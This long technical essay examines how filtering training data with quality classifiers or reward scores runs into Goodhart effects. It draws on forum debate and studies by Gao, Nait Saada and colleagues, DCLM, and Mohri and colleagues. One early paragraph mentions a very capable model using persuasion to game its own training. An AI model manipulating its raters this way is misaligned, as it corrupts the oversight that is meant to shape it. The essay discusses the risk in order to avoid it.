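Buck replied to davidad that KL-penalised training only reweights the model's original outputs by how highly the overseer scores them. He saw no general reason for this to cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n does. Which method is worse at a given reward level depends on how the overseer's score and the true value vary together. He admitted he would have preferred an argument that didn't rely on the penalty. He also cited Gao and colleagues, who found a similar relationship between proxy score and true score for both methods.

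LawrenceC mostly agreed, except when the score has huge upward errors. For example, a pool might contain a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Selecting at random from the sentences above 99 picks the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries, as the p/k cap implies. LawrenceC thought it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to set a KL penalty that does as well, and a calculation supports him. To keep the adversarial sentence below half of the policy's outputs, the penalty's coefficient β has to be above about 7,200. The best ordinary sentence then gets only 1.4% more weight than the worst, so the training has almost no useful effect.

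Erik Jenner questioned whether davidad's comparison was fair. Strong filtering can also destroy correlations, through extremal Goodhart, and filtering might seem safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model. davidad answered that some answers probably get the highest possible approval and are also as useful as possible, so extremal failures shouldn't matter much. Jenner wasn't sure, because raters may prefer simple answers that they can judge confidently, and the simplest convincing answer may be false. Rohin Shah expected extremal problems to be worse for filtering at equal performance, since a filter can reach high scores only by sampling more and more extreme outputs, while reward training can change how the model produces outputs.

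Jenner came to accept part of davidad's case, though he became less certain of it after considering the KL penalty. His example uses two positively correlated normal variables, X and Y. Drawing 1,000 pairs and taking the one with the highest X usually gives a high Y too. Raising the mean of X to the same level, and changing nothing else, applies the same pressure to X but breaks its connection with Y, so Y does not increase.

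davidad's point about causal Goodhart seems right for training documents, because a filter selects pages without changing them. Jenner's objection also applies, because a strict enough filter still reaches the pages where the correlation fails. Some of the filter's apparent safety also comes from how mildly it selects. LawrenceC mentioned that reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats from the original model, while a filter that keeps 10% of a crawl shifts the crawl's distribution by 2.3 nats.

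One later commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggested applying the reward signal to the pretraining corpus instead of the model's outputs, so that a very capable model couldn't use persuasion to game its own training. He added that most of the feedback would then be about text unlike what the model writes, and that the developer would probably need more feedback.

### When a model's own outputs go back through the filter

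All these limits depend on the collection being fixed. A developer can also have a model write new documents, keep the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model on them, and repeat the process with the retrained model. If retraining reproduced the distribution of the kept documents exactly, three rounds of keeping the top 10% would equal one round of keeping the top 0.1%, with a cap of 1,000 instead of 10 and a total movement of 6.9 nats. A developer who looked at each round separately would see only a moderate filter. Under the same assumption, three rounds of best-of-10 would equal one round of best-of-1,000.

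Each retrained model writes new documents rather than only reproducing its training data, and some of these may score higher than anything in the previous round. If scores start out normally distributed, and each new model's outputs vary around the new average as widely as the first model's did around the old one, keeping the top 10% raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations per round, or 5.3 after three. Only about one in 14 million of the first model's outputs scored that high, and its top 0.1% averaged 3.4. Real gains would usually be smaller, because training on selected outputs usually reduces their variety, but the example shows how generating new documents can take selection past the p/k cap. The process is then a search for high scores, even though every training step is ordinary imitation.

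Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, and found that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs people prefer implicitly optimises those preferences and can amplify biases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Airplanes were the most preferred class, and the model generated more of them with successive rounds. If a classifier scored boilerplate highly, boilerplate would accumulate in the same way.

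Both papers also cover mixing real data into each round. Ferbach and colleagues found that this stabilises the loop. In the 2025 experiments it pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to protect against people who selected outputs maliciously.

The p/k cap suggests how much might be enough. Let each round's training set consist of a fraction h of unfiltered real documents, with filtered model outputs as the rest. In the worst case, a bad kind of document that makes up a share s of one training set makes up

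h·p + (1 − h)·s/k

of the next, until it fills all the filtered outputs. With p = 0.1%, k = 10% and half of each training set real, its share goes from 0.1% to 0.55%, 2.8%, 14% and then 50%, where it stays. The growth levels off by itself only if h is greater than 1 − k, which here means more than 90% real documents. At 95%, the share settles at about 0.2%. This assumes that each model reproduces its training mix and that every document of the bad kind passes, so a real loop could need much less.

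A developer who filters a new web crawl every year can create such a loop without anyone intending it. The same arithmetic applies if h is the part of the crawl that people wrote and models trained on earlier filtered crawls wrote the rest.

The score may also change between rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose preferences shift in response to what the model produces. These shifts change where the process settles and add a risk that preferences drift and outputs lose variety. The paper presents an algorithm that chooses which real reference data to mix in and how much, and tests it on image models and on GPT-2, an older language model, trained on news articles. A developer would face the equivalent when retraining a quality classifier on new ratings from people who have grown used to machine-written prose.

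## A 2021 test of stricter filtering on a 1.3-billion-parameter model

By 2021 many developers filtered web text with classifiers and generally assumed that a stricter filter would give better training data. Leo Gao, a researcher at EleutherAI, tested this assumption in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) by filtering Common Crawl at six levels of strictness and training language models on the results. It seems to have been the first experiment to vary strictness while holding the rest of the training fixed. Earlier work had mostly compared a single filtered dataset with unfiltered text, with mixed results. For example, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) had found that one filtered web dataset did worse than unfiltered Common Crawl on certain tasks.

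### GPT-3's filter and its random threshold

Gao copied the filtering method that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell a trusted sample from unfiltered Common Crawl (Brown, Mann et al., *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The trusted sample included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

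The filter had no fixed threshold. For each document, a program drew a random number τ from a Pareto distribution and kept the document if τ was greater than 1 − score. According to the documentation of NumPy, the software library that supplied the random numbers, this version of the distribution starts at zero. The chance of keeping a document is therefore

(2 − score)^(−α),

where α sets the strictness. A document with a score of 1 always passes, while a document with a score of 0 passes with probability 1/2^α. OpenAI used α = 9, which lets through about one zero-scoring document in 512. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that looked unlike the trusted sample. They reported that the filter improved the model's predictions on a range of text samples, but did not publish a comparison of different settings.

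Classifiers of this type tend to score most of the web poorly, as *AboutMe* (2024) reported in a study of several filters. A strict fixed threshold would remove all of those low-scoring pages, whereas the random threshold keeps a small sample of them.

This rule depends on the scores themselves as well as their ranking, so the same α can discard different amounts with different classifiers. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, discarding about 98.7% by size. Removing duplicates accounts for only a small part of that. Gao's classifier would have discarded about 94% of documents at α = 9, judging by its discard rates at lower settings.

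### Six training sets of equal size

OpenAI had not released its data or classifier, so Gao used a fastText classifier trained to separate OpenWebText2 from Common Crawl. OpenWebText2, an open collection modelled on WebText, also uses Reddit votes to select pages. A high score therefore meant that a page resembled pages Reddit users had upvoted, which is not the same as being good training text.

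| α | Documents discarded | Chance of keeping a page that scores 0 | Chance of keeping a page that scores 0.5 | Most that any kind of page can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 67% | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 44% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 76% | 13% | 30% | 4.2 times |
| 4 | 83% | 6% | 20% | 6.0 times |
| 5 | 88% | 3% | 13% | 8.1 times |
| 8 | 93% | 0.4% | 4% | 14.6 times |

The discard rates are Gao's, and the other columns follow from the formula and the 1/k cap. The mildest filter discarded 41% of documents, but largely at random, so the share of zero-scoring pages fell by only about 15%. All six settings applied some filtering.

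Every training set contained 40 GB of text, so a shortage of text can't explain a drop in performance. Stricter filters required more raw text from the crawl to produce 40 GB, and the strictest required about nine times as much as the mildest. A developer with a fixed crawl would also have less text to train on after stricter filtering.

The models had 1.3 billion parameters and the same design settings as the GPT-3 model of that size. Each trained for 25,000 steps, with 256 text sequences per step. If each sequence had 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), as in GPT-3, each model trained on about 13 billion tokens, probably a little more than one pass through its 40 GB of text. OpenAI had trained its own model of that size on 300 billion tokens, so Gao's runs were short even for the time.

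### Accuracy rises, then falls

Gao tested the models on 13 tasks without further training. The tasks included answering questions about physical common sense (PiQA) and biomedical research (PubmedQA), and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Average accuracy across the tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell.

Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On several, accuracy stayed near chance or varied too much to show a trend, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also showed little pattern. On most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell as filtering became stricter. The best setting differed between tasks, for example between PiQA and LAMBADA, and accuracy dropped much more suddenly on PubmedQA than on the others. On almost every task, a model trained on less heavily filtered data did best.

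That last result is probably the most useful to a developer, because it doesn't depend on locating the peak exactly. Gao tested one kind of classifier and one model size, and did not expect the same thresholds to suit other tasks, classifiers or datasets.

The error bars also reflect only how much the scores might change with different test questions, not how much they might change if Gao repeated the training with a different random starting point or a different 40 GB sample. Two models trained at the same strictness would not score exactly the same, so without repeated runs it is hard to tell how much of a small difference comes from the filter.

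The smallest tasks have so few questions that their scores are quite uncertain. In GPT-3's evaluation, CommitmentBank had 56 questions and COPA had 100. If Gao's versions were the same size and the models got half the answers right, these two tasks alone would give the 13-task average a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Differences between the models are somewhat less uncertain than this suggests, because all the models answered the same questions. Scores also rose and then fell on several separate tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance than the same pattern on one task.

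### Books and medical abstracts

Gao suspected that the filter was removing whole kinds of text because they were rare in OpenWebText2, even when they were well written. To check, he trained another fastText classifier to tell BookCorpus2 from OpenWebText, an earlier collection similar to OpenWebText2. BookCorpus2 consists of books by authors without a publisher. He then used the classifier to estimate how much of each filtered training set resembled BookCorpus2.

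As the filter became stricter, the share of book-like text stayed roughly flat until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share should rise if the filter selects good writing in general, because junk pages look nothing like books, and fall if it selects pages similar to OpenWebText2. Gao repeated the test with PubMed Abstracts, a collection of biomedical paper summaries, and found a similar pattern with an earlier drop.

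Both results support his suspicion, but the second classifier compares books only with OpenWebText, so the average could fall even if the amount of fiction stayed the same. This would happen if a stricter filter replaced junk with news articles and the classifier rated news as less book-like than junk. Some of the decline could therefore come from the choice of comparison, and Gao did not count the books directly.

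A year later, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) provided better evidence that classifiers of this kind depend on subject matter. The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, applied it to articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, and analysed 10,000 opinion pieces for features associated with high scores. Compared with an article about food, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles twice as long scored 9 points higher, while those using "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The scores also didn't correlate with factuality ratings of news sources or with literary awards.

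Some of these differences might reflect real quality, since students may take more care over an article about an election than over a restaurant review. But a 35-point gap between subjects is large, and a stricter filter increases its effect on which pages pass. A page that scores 0.75 is 1.3 times as likely to pass as one that scores 0.40 when α = 1, and seven times as likely when α = 8.

### Was it regressional Goodhart?

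Gao attributed the fall in accuracy to regressional Goodhart. In his account, the strictest filters kept documents that superficially resembled the trusted sample instead of good documents.

Gao's 2021 label, "regressional", doesn't explain the fall. In the worked model, independent errors lowered the average quality of the kept pages only when the errors had heavy tails. The random threshold doesn't change this, because a higher α always shifts the kept set towards higher scores. A year later, Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward training. They showed that regressional Goodhart with normal errors implies a steady rise in the true score, and they attributed most of the decline they observed to extremal Goodhart. The 2021 label is correct only if "regressional" covers every imperfect proxy, the broad usage that grue_slinky objected to.

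Extremal Goodhart is possible here, but it fits less well than it does in reward training, because Gao's classifier had been trained on a sample of Common Crawl and the pages it scored were mostly of a familiar kind. Accuracy on LAMBADA also began to drop fairly early, when the filter was discarding roughly 80% of documents. At that level, a page with a middling score of 0.5 still had a 20% to 30% chance of passing, so the filter was far from keeping only the most extreme pages. However, Gao did not have people rate pages at different scores, so there could still be a group of bad pages near the top.

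A third explanation is that the classifier's errors depended on the domain, meaning the kind of text. Suppose a crawl is 20% news articles, 20% stories and 60% junk. The news and the stories are equally good, but the classifier gives news 0.8, stories 0.4 and junk 0.1. Gao's rule would then produce these training sets:

| α | Discarded | News | Stories | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
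| 2 | 62% | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 19% | 35% |
| 4 | 83% | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 8 | 95% | 85% | 9% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but the discard rates are within two percentage points of Gao's at every setting. The share of stories also resembles his curve for book-like text, staying flat until the filter discards about 60% and then falling. Mild filtering removes stories at a higher rate than news but a lower rate than junk, and the two effects on their share nearly cancel. Once much of the junk is gone, the difference between stories and news has the larger effect, so the share of stories falls.

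In this example, the average page keeps improving because the share of junk falls at every step. But a model trained on the strictest set would have seen far fewer stories, and might do worse on a task that depends on them. The example also suggests why accuracy on LAMBADA peaked later than the share of book-like text. For a while, the benefit of less junk could have outweighed the harm from fewer stories. Gao offered a different explanation, that LAMBADA's passages are not very similar to BookCorpus2.

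Domain-dependent errors and a loss of variety are easy to confuse but have different remedies. If the classifier underrates stories, a better classifier would fix the problem. But if training requires many kinds of text, filtering by even a perfect quality score could do harm, as with the forum posts about boilers.

Gao's results fit a combination of the two better than noise alone. Noise would not explain why the best setting differed between tasks, or why text resembling medical abstracts disappeared earlier than text resembling books. The evidence is indirect, because nobody put the missing domains back to see whether accuracy recovered. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* later examined whether classifiers of this kind identify better text.

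A more direct test would make the filter stricter within each domain while keeping the mix of domains fixed. If accuracy no longer fell, the changing mix would be the likely cause of the original drop. If it still fell, the cause would have to lie within the domains, either because the highest-scoring pages were worse or because stricter filtering reduced the variety of pages within each domain.

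## What a quality classifier selects: the Apple and Oxford study

Gao thought his strictest filters had kept pages that only superficially resembled the trusted sample, but resemblance only loosely describes what a classifier like his measures. In *The data-quality illusion* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and Oxford worked out what such a classifier would measure if it made no mistakes. They then trained models on pages that real classifiers had selected. In June 2026 they revised the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, under the title *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

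### The ratio behind the score

The developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and the web collection, each labelled with its source. Suppose one kind of page makes up a share p_H of the trusted set and p_L of the web collection. If the classifier gives such a page the score s, the usual training objective charges it −ln s when the page is from the trusted set and −ln(1 − s) when it is from the web. Its average loss on this kind of page is then proportional to

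−p_H·ln s − p_L·ln(1 − s),

which is smallest at

s = p_H / (p_H + p_L) = r / (1 + r), where r = p_H / p_L.

The score rises with r, so an ideal classifier ranks pages by how much more common they are in the trusted set than on the web. Training on unequal numbers of documents from the two sets would multiply every r by the same constant and leave the ranking unchanged.

For example, suppose the trusted set is a sample of well-written pages, and the two pages to be scored are a news report and an explanation of how tides work.

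| Kind of page | Per million trusted pages | Per million web pages | Ratio r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Explanation of tides | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.98 |

In the trusted set, pages like the news report are ten times as common as pages like the explanation of tides. The explanation still scores higher because pages like it are so rare on the web. Halving a page's frequency on the web raises r as much as doubling its frequency in the trusted set. A filter that requires r to be at least 5 would drop the news report, however well written.

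Any feature that separates the two sets can raise the score, including features the developer doesn't care about. One of the trusted sets in the study was OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Judged by the ratio, this bias wasn't a mistake, because length does help to tell the two sets apart. Changing the mix of lengths in OpenOrca didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also matched the web sample to OpenOrca's shorter lengths.

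### Accuracy and loss move apart

For the main experiments, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They used a small language model to convert each document into a list of 384 numbers, trained a simple classifier on those numbers, and kept the top-scoring fraction k of documents. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each. Every filtered set was large enough to train a model without repeating data.

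The Apple and Oxford researchers measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They chose it because even small models do better than chance on it. They also measured the model's loss on the trusted set, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction.

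| Trusted set | Contents | ARC-Easy accuracy as k shrinks | Loss on the trusted set as k shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 3 million answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | generally rises | falls, then rises |
| KnowledgePile | 1 million science blog posts and papers | generally rises | falls, then rises |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | machine-written instruction data and Reddit explanations | generally rises | falls, then rises |
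| openwebmath | 6.3 million mathematical web pages | rises, then dips | falls, then rises |
| ARC-Easy | about 2,250 of the school questions | rises, to the highest level of all | falls throughout |

With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The same filters gave higher accuracy on the school questions. As filtering got stricter, accuracy mostly kept rising, whereas Gao's rose and then fell. Only openwebmath produced a similar dip, probably because its highest-scoring pages are too specialised to help with general science questions.

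Nait Saada and colleagues interpret the loss as a measure of how far the filtered data are from the trusted set. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that the model has unlimited capacity and reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly. Under that assumption, the model's loss on the trusted set equals the trusted set's entropy, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence between the trusted set and the filtered data. If only the divergence changes with k, a rising loss means that the filtered data are moving away from the trusted set.

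Taken literally, the assumption implies a different curve from the one in the experiments. While the filter removes only kinds of pages that never occur in the trusted set, every remaining kind becomes 1/k times as common, where k is the fraction of pages kept, and the divergence falls by ln(1/k). Once the filter removes every page of a kind that does occur there, a model that perfectly copies the filtered data gives that kind zero probability, and the divergence becomes infinite. Even before that point, keeping 10% of pages would reduce the loss by only 2.3 nats per document, or about 0.002 nats per token for a document of 1,000 tokens.

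Real models can predict kinds of text that were missing from their training data, though less well, so the measured loss stays finite. They also have limited capacity and training, so replacing junk with relevant text probably helps them by much more than 0.002 nats per token. The U-shaped curve is good evidence that strict filtering made these models worse at predicting the trusted text. It is weaker evidence about distance between datasets, because part of the curve depends on the way small models learn.

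### Ten groups of trusted documents

Many trusted documents, like the news report, resemble pages that are common on the web. The ratio also suggests that the models should get worse at predicting these documents, because a strict filter removes the web pages they resemble. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues scored KnowledgePile's own documents with the classifier, divided them by score into ten equal groups, and measured each model's loss on each group.

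As k shrank, loss on the highest-scoring group kept falling, while loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gives the U-shape. In effect, the filter divides the trusted set as well as the web, and a strict threshold selects web pages that resemble only part of the trusted set.

In the numerical representation that the classifier used, the high-scoring groups lay closer to the ARC-Easy benchmark than the low-scoring ones did. The researchers also continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either all of KnowledgePile or only its top-scoring tenth, with the same number of tokens. Only training on the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy.

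Low-scoring trusted documents resemble a web collection full of noisy text, so the researchers infer that they are probably of lower quality. This is plausible for some of them, but a well-written news report would also score low because it is a common kind of page. Both pieces of evidence concern usefulness for particular tests, and neither involved reading the low-scoring documents to see whether they were badly written.

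### Matching the trusted set directly

A developer who wants data like the trusted set can use importance sampling instead. This method also starts from the ratio r but uses it as a weight, so a kind of page with r = 40 becomes 40 times as common in the training data. Multiplying p_L by r gives p_H, so ideally the sample has the same mix as the trusted set.

| Training data | News reports per million | Explanations of tides per million |
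|---|---|---|
| Whole web collection | 100 | 0.5 |
| Filter that keeps the top 10% | 0 | 5 |
| Importance sampling | 200 | 20 |

The filter in this example removes every news report and makes explanations of tides ten times as common, the most the 1/k cap allows. Importance sampling keeps both and isn't subject to that cap, so a badly overestimated ratio could make a rare kind of page much more common than a filter could.

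Nait Saada and colleagues used CRISP, an importance sampling method that sorts web pages into clusters and samples from them to match the trusted set. They used 4,096 clusters for OpenOrca and 260,000 for ARC-Easy. In both cases, models trained on the sampled pages predicted the trusted set well. CRISP also led to better ARC-Easy accuracy when ARC-Easy was the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, however, the classifier filter gave higher accuracy, even though the data it selected were less like OpenOrca.

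*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that training on filtered web pages can beat training directly on the trusted set, even when that set is large enough to train on. This casts doubt on a common justification for filtering, which is that developers would train on the trusted set if they had more of it.

With ideal classifiers, filtering a second time with a new classifier trained after the first pass would do no more than tighten the threshold. If the second classifier compares the original trusted set with the pages that passed, each page's ratio is k times its first-pass value, so the order stays the same and the second pass has the same effect as a stricter threshold. If it compares the pages that passed with the whole web collection, the ratio is 1/k for every page that passed and 0 for every other page, so the classifier can't rank the kept pages. Any further gain would have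 to come from the ways real classifiers differ from the ideal one.

### A test of quality that the scores fail

Accuracy on one benchmark is a narrow basis for calling one dataset better than another, so Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a more general test. It compares two models, one trained on a clean dataset and the other on the same number of documents from a dirty dataset, by their loss on the dirty data. The clean dataset is "better data-conditioned" if its model's loss is no higher than the other model's.

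A model trained on clean data can predict dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data itself, because real training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from. With enough data and a perfect training algorithm, the model trained on dirty data would always predict such data best.

The researchers first tried the test on data whose quality they controlled. They made versions of RedPajama-V2 by shuffling the tokens within different shares of the documents. Models trained on a less shuffled version generally had a lower loss on a more shuffled version than models trained on that more shuffled version. The exception was models trained on text with no shuffled documents. Fitted curves for models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggested that the pattern depended only mildly on model size and amount of training data.

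With OpenOrca as the trusted set, the classifier's scores produced no such order. When the researchers divided web pages into bands by score, pages from the middle bands were better training data by this test than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. A model trained on pages from the middle bands predicted the top pages better than a model trained on the top pages themselves. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

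The test may be too strict for a quality score. A model trained on polished essays would probably predict teenagers' forum posts worse than a model trained on forum posts, yet most readers would call the essays better written. Shuffling tokens destroys information without changing the subject or style, whereas selecting by a classifier's score changes all three together. Failing the test is good evidence that the score behaves partly like a measure of subject and style, but it doesn't rule out that high-scoring pages are also better written. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* keeps the training-based definition of quality and reports that small experiments can reliably estimate quality in this sense.

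### Two intended properties, two verdicts

Whether the proxy failed in these experiments depends on what the developer wanted from it. If the developer wanted text that resembles the trusted set, every trusted set except ARC-Easy showed a clear Goodhart effect. Mild filtering improved prediction of the trusted text, and stricter filtering made it worse. If the developer wanted accuracy on ARC-Easy, raising the threshold mostly kept helping, and accuracy declined only with openwebmath.

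The failure of resemblance is closest to extremal Goodhart. While the filter is removing junk, text with a higher ratio also resembles the trusted set more closely, because junk is rare in the trusted set and common on the web. Once the junk is gone, the filter starts removing ordinary text that the trusted set also contains, and a higher ratio no longer means closer resemblance. This doesn't require noise or a search for high scores, and it would happen even if the classifier computed the ratio perfectly.

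Benchmark accuracy is also only a proxy, since developers want models that are useful outside the tests. The researchers found that no trusted set was best on every benchmark. OpenOrca was closest to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and KnowledgePile was closest to ARC-Easy. Someone who wants high test scores can therefore search for a trusted set that raises them.

### Dataset designers as the search

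Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran such a search openly and on a large scale in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). The project's classifier is the one that gave non-English sites such high scores in Ostendorff's comparison. DCLM is a competition in building training sets. Entrants start from the same pool of Common Crawl text and use the same training recipes, and the organisers compare the resulting models on 53 tasks. The organisers ran 416 experiments themselves to build a strong first entry.

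One set of experiments compared seven ways to select documents from a web dataset that simpler rules had already cleaned. The models trained on the selected documents had about 1.4 billion parameters. The main measure, Core, is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Selection method | Basis for selection | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 |
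| PageRank | links between pages | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on BGE embeddings | a language model's numerical summary of the page | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | a language model's answer on whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | how predictable the text is to a small language model | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | how confident a small language model is about plausible next words | 29.2 |
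| fastText classifier | resemblance to instruction data and Reddit explanations | 30.2 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no selection. The best was a lightweight fastText classifier, which beat the more elaborate classifier built on language-model embeddings. This order would have been hard to predict without training the models.

Li and colleagues then varied the fastText classifier's trusted set in experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. When the filter kept the top 10% of documents, OpenHermes and ELI5 together gave a Core score of 41.0. An approximation of GPT-3's trusted sources gave 37.5, Wikipedia gave 35.7, and OpenWebText2, the set Gao had used, gave 34.7. With OpenHermes and ELI5, keeping 15% of documents reduced the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% reduced it to 38.7. They therefore chose 10%. Because this was the strictest of the three thresholds, the comparison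 can't show where stricter filtering would have started to lower the score.

The gains carried over to a longer training run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points above the best earlier model with open training data, while using 40% less compute. The classifier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the pipeline included other cleaning steps and the final training mix also contained code and mathematics.

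In these experiments, the designers tried many filters, trained a model on each one's output, and kept the filter whose model did best on benchmarks. This is best-of-n sampling applied to filters, with benchmark results as the proxy. The models themselves were not optimized to raise a score, and the classifiers did not change in response to benchmarks. The search is slow compared with reward training because each comparison requires a full training run. Li and colleagues showed that datasets rank in much the same order with small models as with large ones, which reduces the compute needed for each comparison and makes a longer search practical.

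When designers test several filters and keep the one that scores best, some of its lead is luck. If repeated runs of the same filter varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of seven equally good filters would score about 0.7 points above their average. Luck of that size would not explain the fastText classifier's 2.7-point gain over no filtering, but the classifier's 1-point lead over the runner-up is less certain. This effect is regressional Goodhart in the choice of filter, and it would grow slowly as designers tried more filters.

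A more serious risk is that the search finds filters that suit the tests better than they suit other uses. The winning trusted set consists largely of questions or instructions followed by clear answers, and most benchmarks consist of questions. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with each of the trusted sets they compared, stricter filtering moved the numerical representations of the selected pages closer to those of common benchmarks. They also found OpenHermes and ELI5 a good choice across tasks, which supports the original result but relies on the same kind of test.

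DCLM's rules forbid entrants to use test data, which keeps a filter from selecting copies of the questions. Designers can still choose a filter because its pages prepare a model for that style of question. A broad suite of tests makes this harder, since a filter has to help on many tasks at once. Designers could check for the remaining effect by setting aside tasks of a different kind, such as long conversations or practical advice, and looking at those results only after choosing the filter and its threshold.

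## When keeping everything beats filtering: the Stanford scaling study

A strict threshold can do harm even when the score ranks every page correctly, because it leaves fewer pages to learn from. Gao avoided this effect by training every model on 40 GB of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) let the training set shrink as the filter got stricter. With enough compute, they got their best results without filtering.

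The ten-group example shows how a shortage of pages alone can change the best threshold. Suppose the whole collection is 10 units of pages, and each repeat pass over a page is worth half as much as the pass before it. The table adds up the quality of the pages a model trains on, with this discount for repeats.

| Training length | Keep 30% | Keep 50% | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 22 | 21 | 15 |
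| 10 units | 39 | 53 | 50 |
| 20 units | 44 | 66 | 75 |

Of these three options, the strictest filter is best for a developer with little compute, and no filter is best for one with a lot. The score's errors are the same in every row, so a best threshold that loosens as compute grows doesn't by itself show that the score has failed.

### Five filters on one sample of the web

Mohri and colleagues drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl from before 2023. They used steps from the DCLM pipeline to make five filtered versions of the sample.

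| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | a high score from a language classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
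| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages with a high quality score, after deduplication | 2.1% | 14 million |

Only DCLM-Baseline ranks pages by quality, so the other four comparisons provide little evidence about quality scores.

The researchers wanted the best model each dataset could produce, however much compute it took. They varied the number of parameters from 15 million upwards and trained on up to 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, or about 150 passes over the full sample. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so limits how closely it can memorise repeated text.

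Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point earlier in training. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely to do better on the unfiltered sample than on data from the four looser filters, however long it trained. As total compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst of the six datasets to the best.

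These results mainly concern loss on the English part of C4 (filtered web text), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Cosmopedia (machine-written text). Models trained on the raw crawl predicted these collections better than models trained on filtered text did. This is surprising because all three collections are curated or synthetic, so they might be expected to favour the models trained on filtered text.

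But lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, strict filters often raised accuracy on school science questions while making the trusted text harder to predict. Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on three question-answering benchmarks and found trends roughly the same as those for loss, but much noisier.

### Too few pages or the wrong pages?

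In this experiment, a model trained on a random 2.1% of pages would probably also do worse than one trained on the full sample. DCLM-Baseline's worse result therefore doesn't show by itself that its score picks bad pages. Comparing DCLM-Baseline with a random sample of the same size would test the score better.

Mohri and colleagues recognised that 14 million tokens might be too few for a fair test, so they also tried giving DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still performed better with large enough models and enough training. This makes extreme scarcity of filtered data a less likely explanation, but the unfiltered sample was nearly seven times as large even in this experiment.

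Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, measured the harm from data scarcity more directly. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, varying how many of those tokens were unique. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Score with the usual weight decay | Score with the best weight decay tested |
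|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Every row uses the same filter, so the decline comes from repetition, not from worse pages. Doubling the weight decay reversed more than half of the decline at ten passes.

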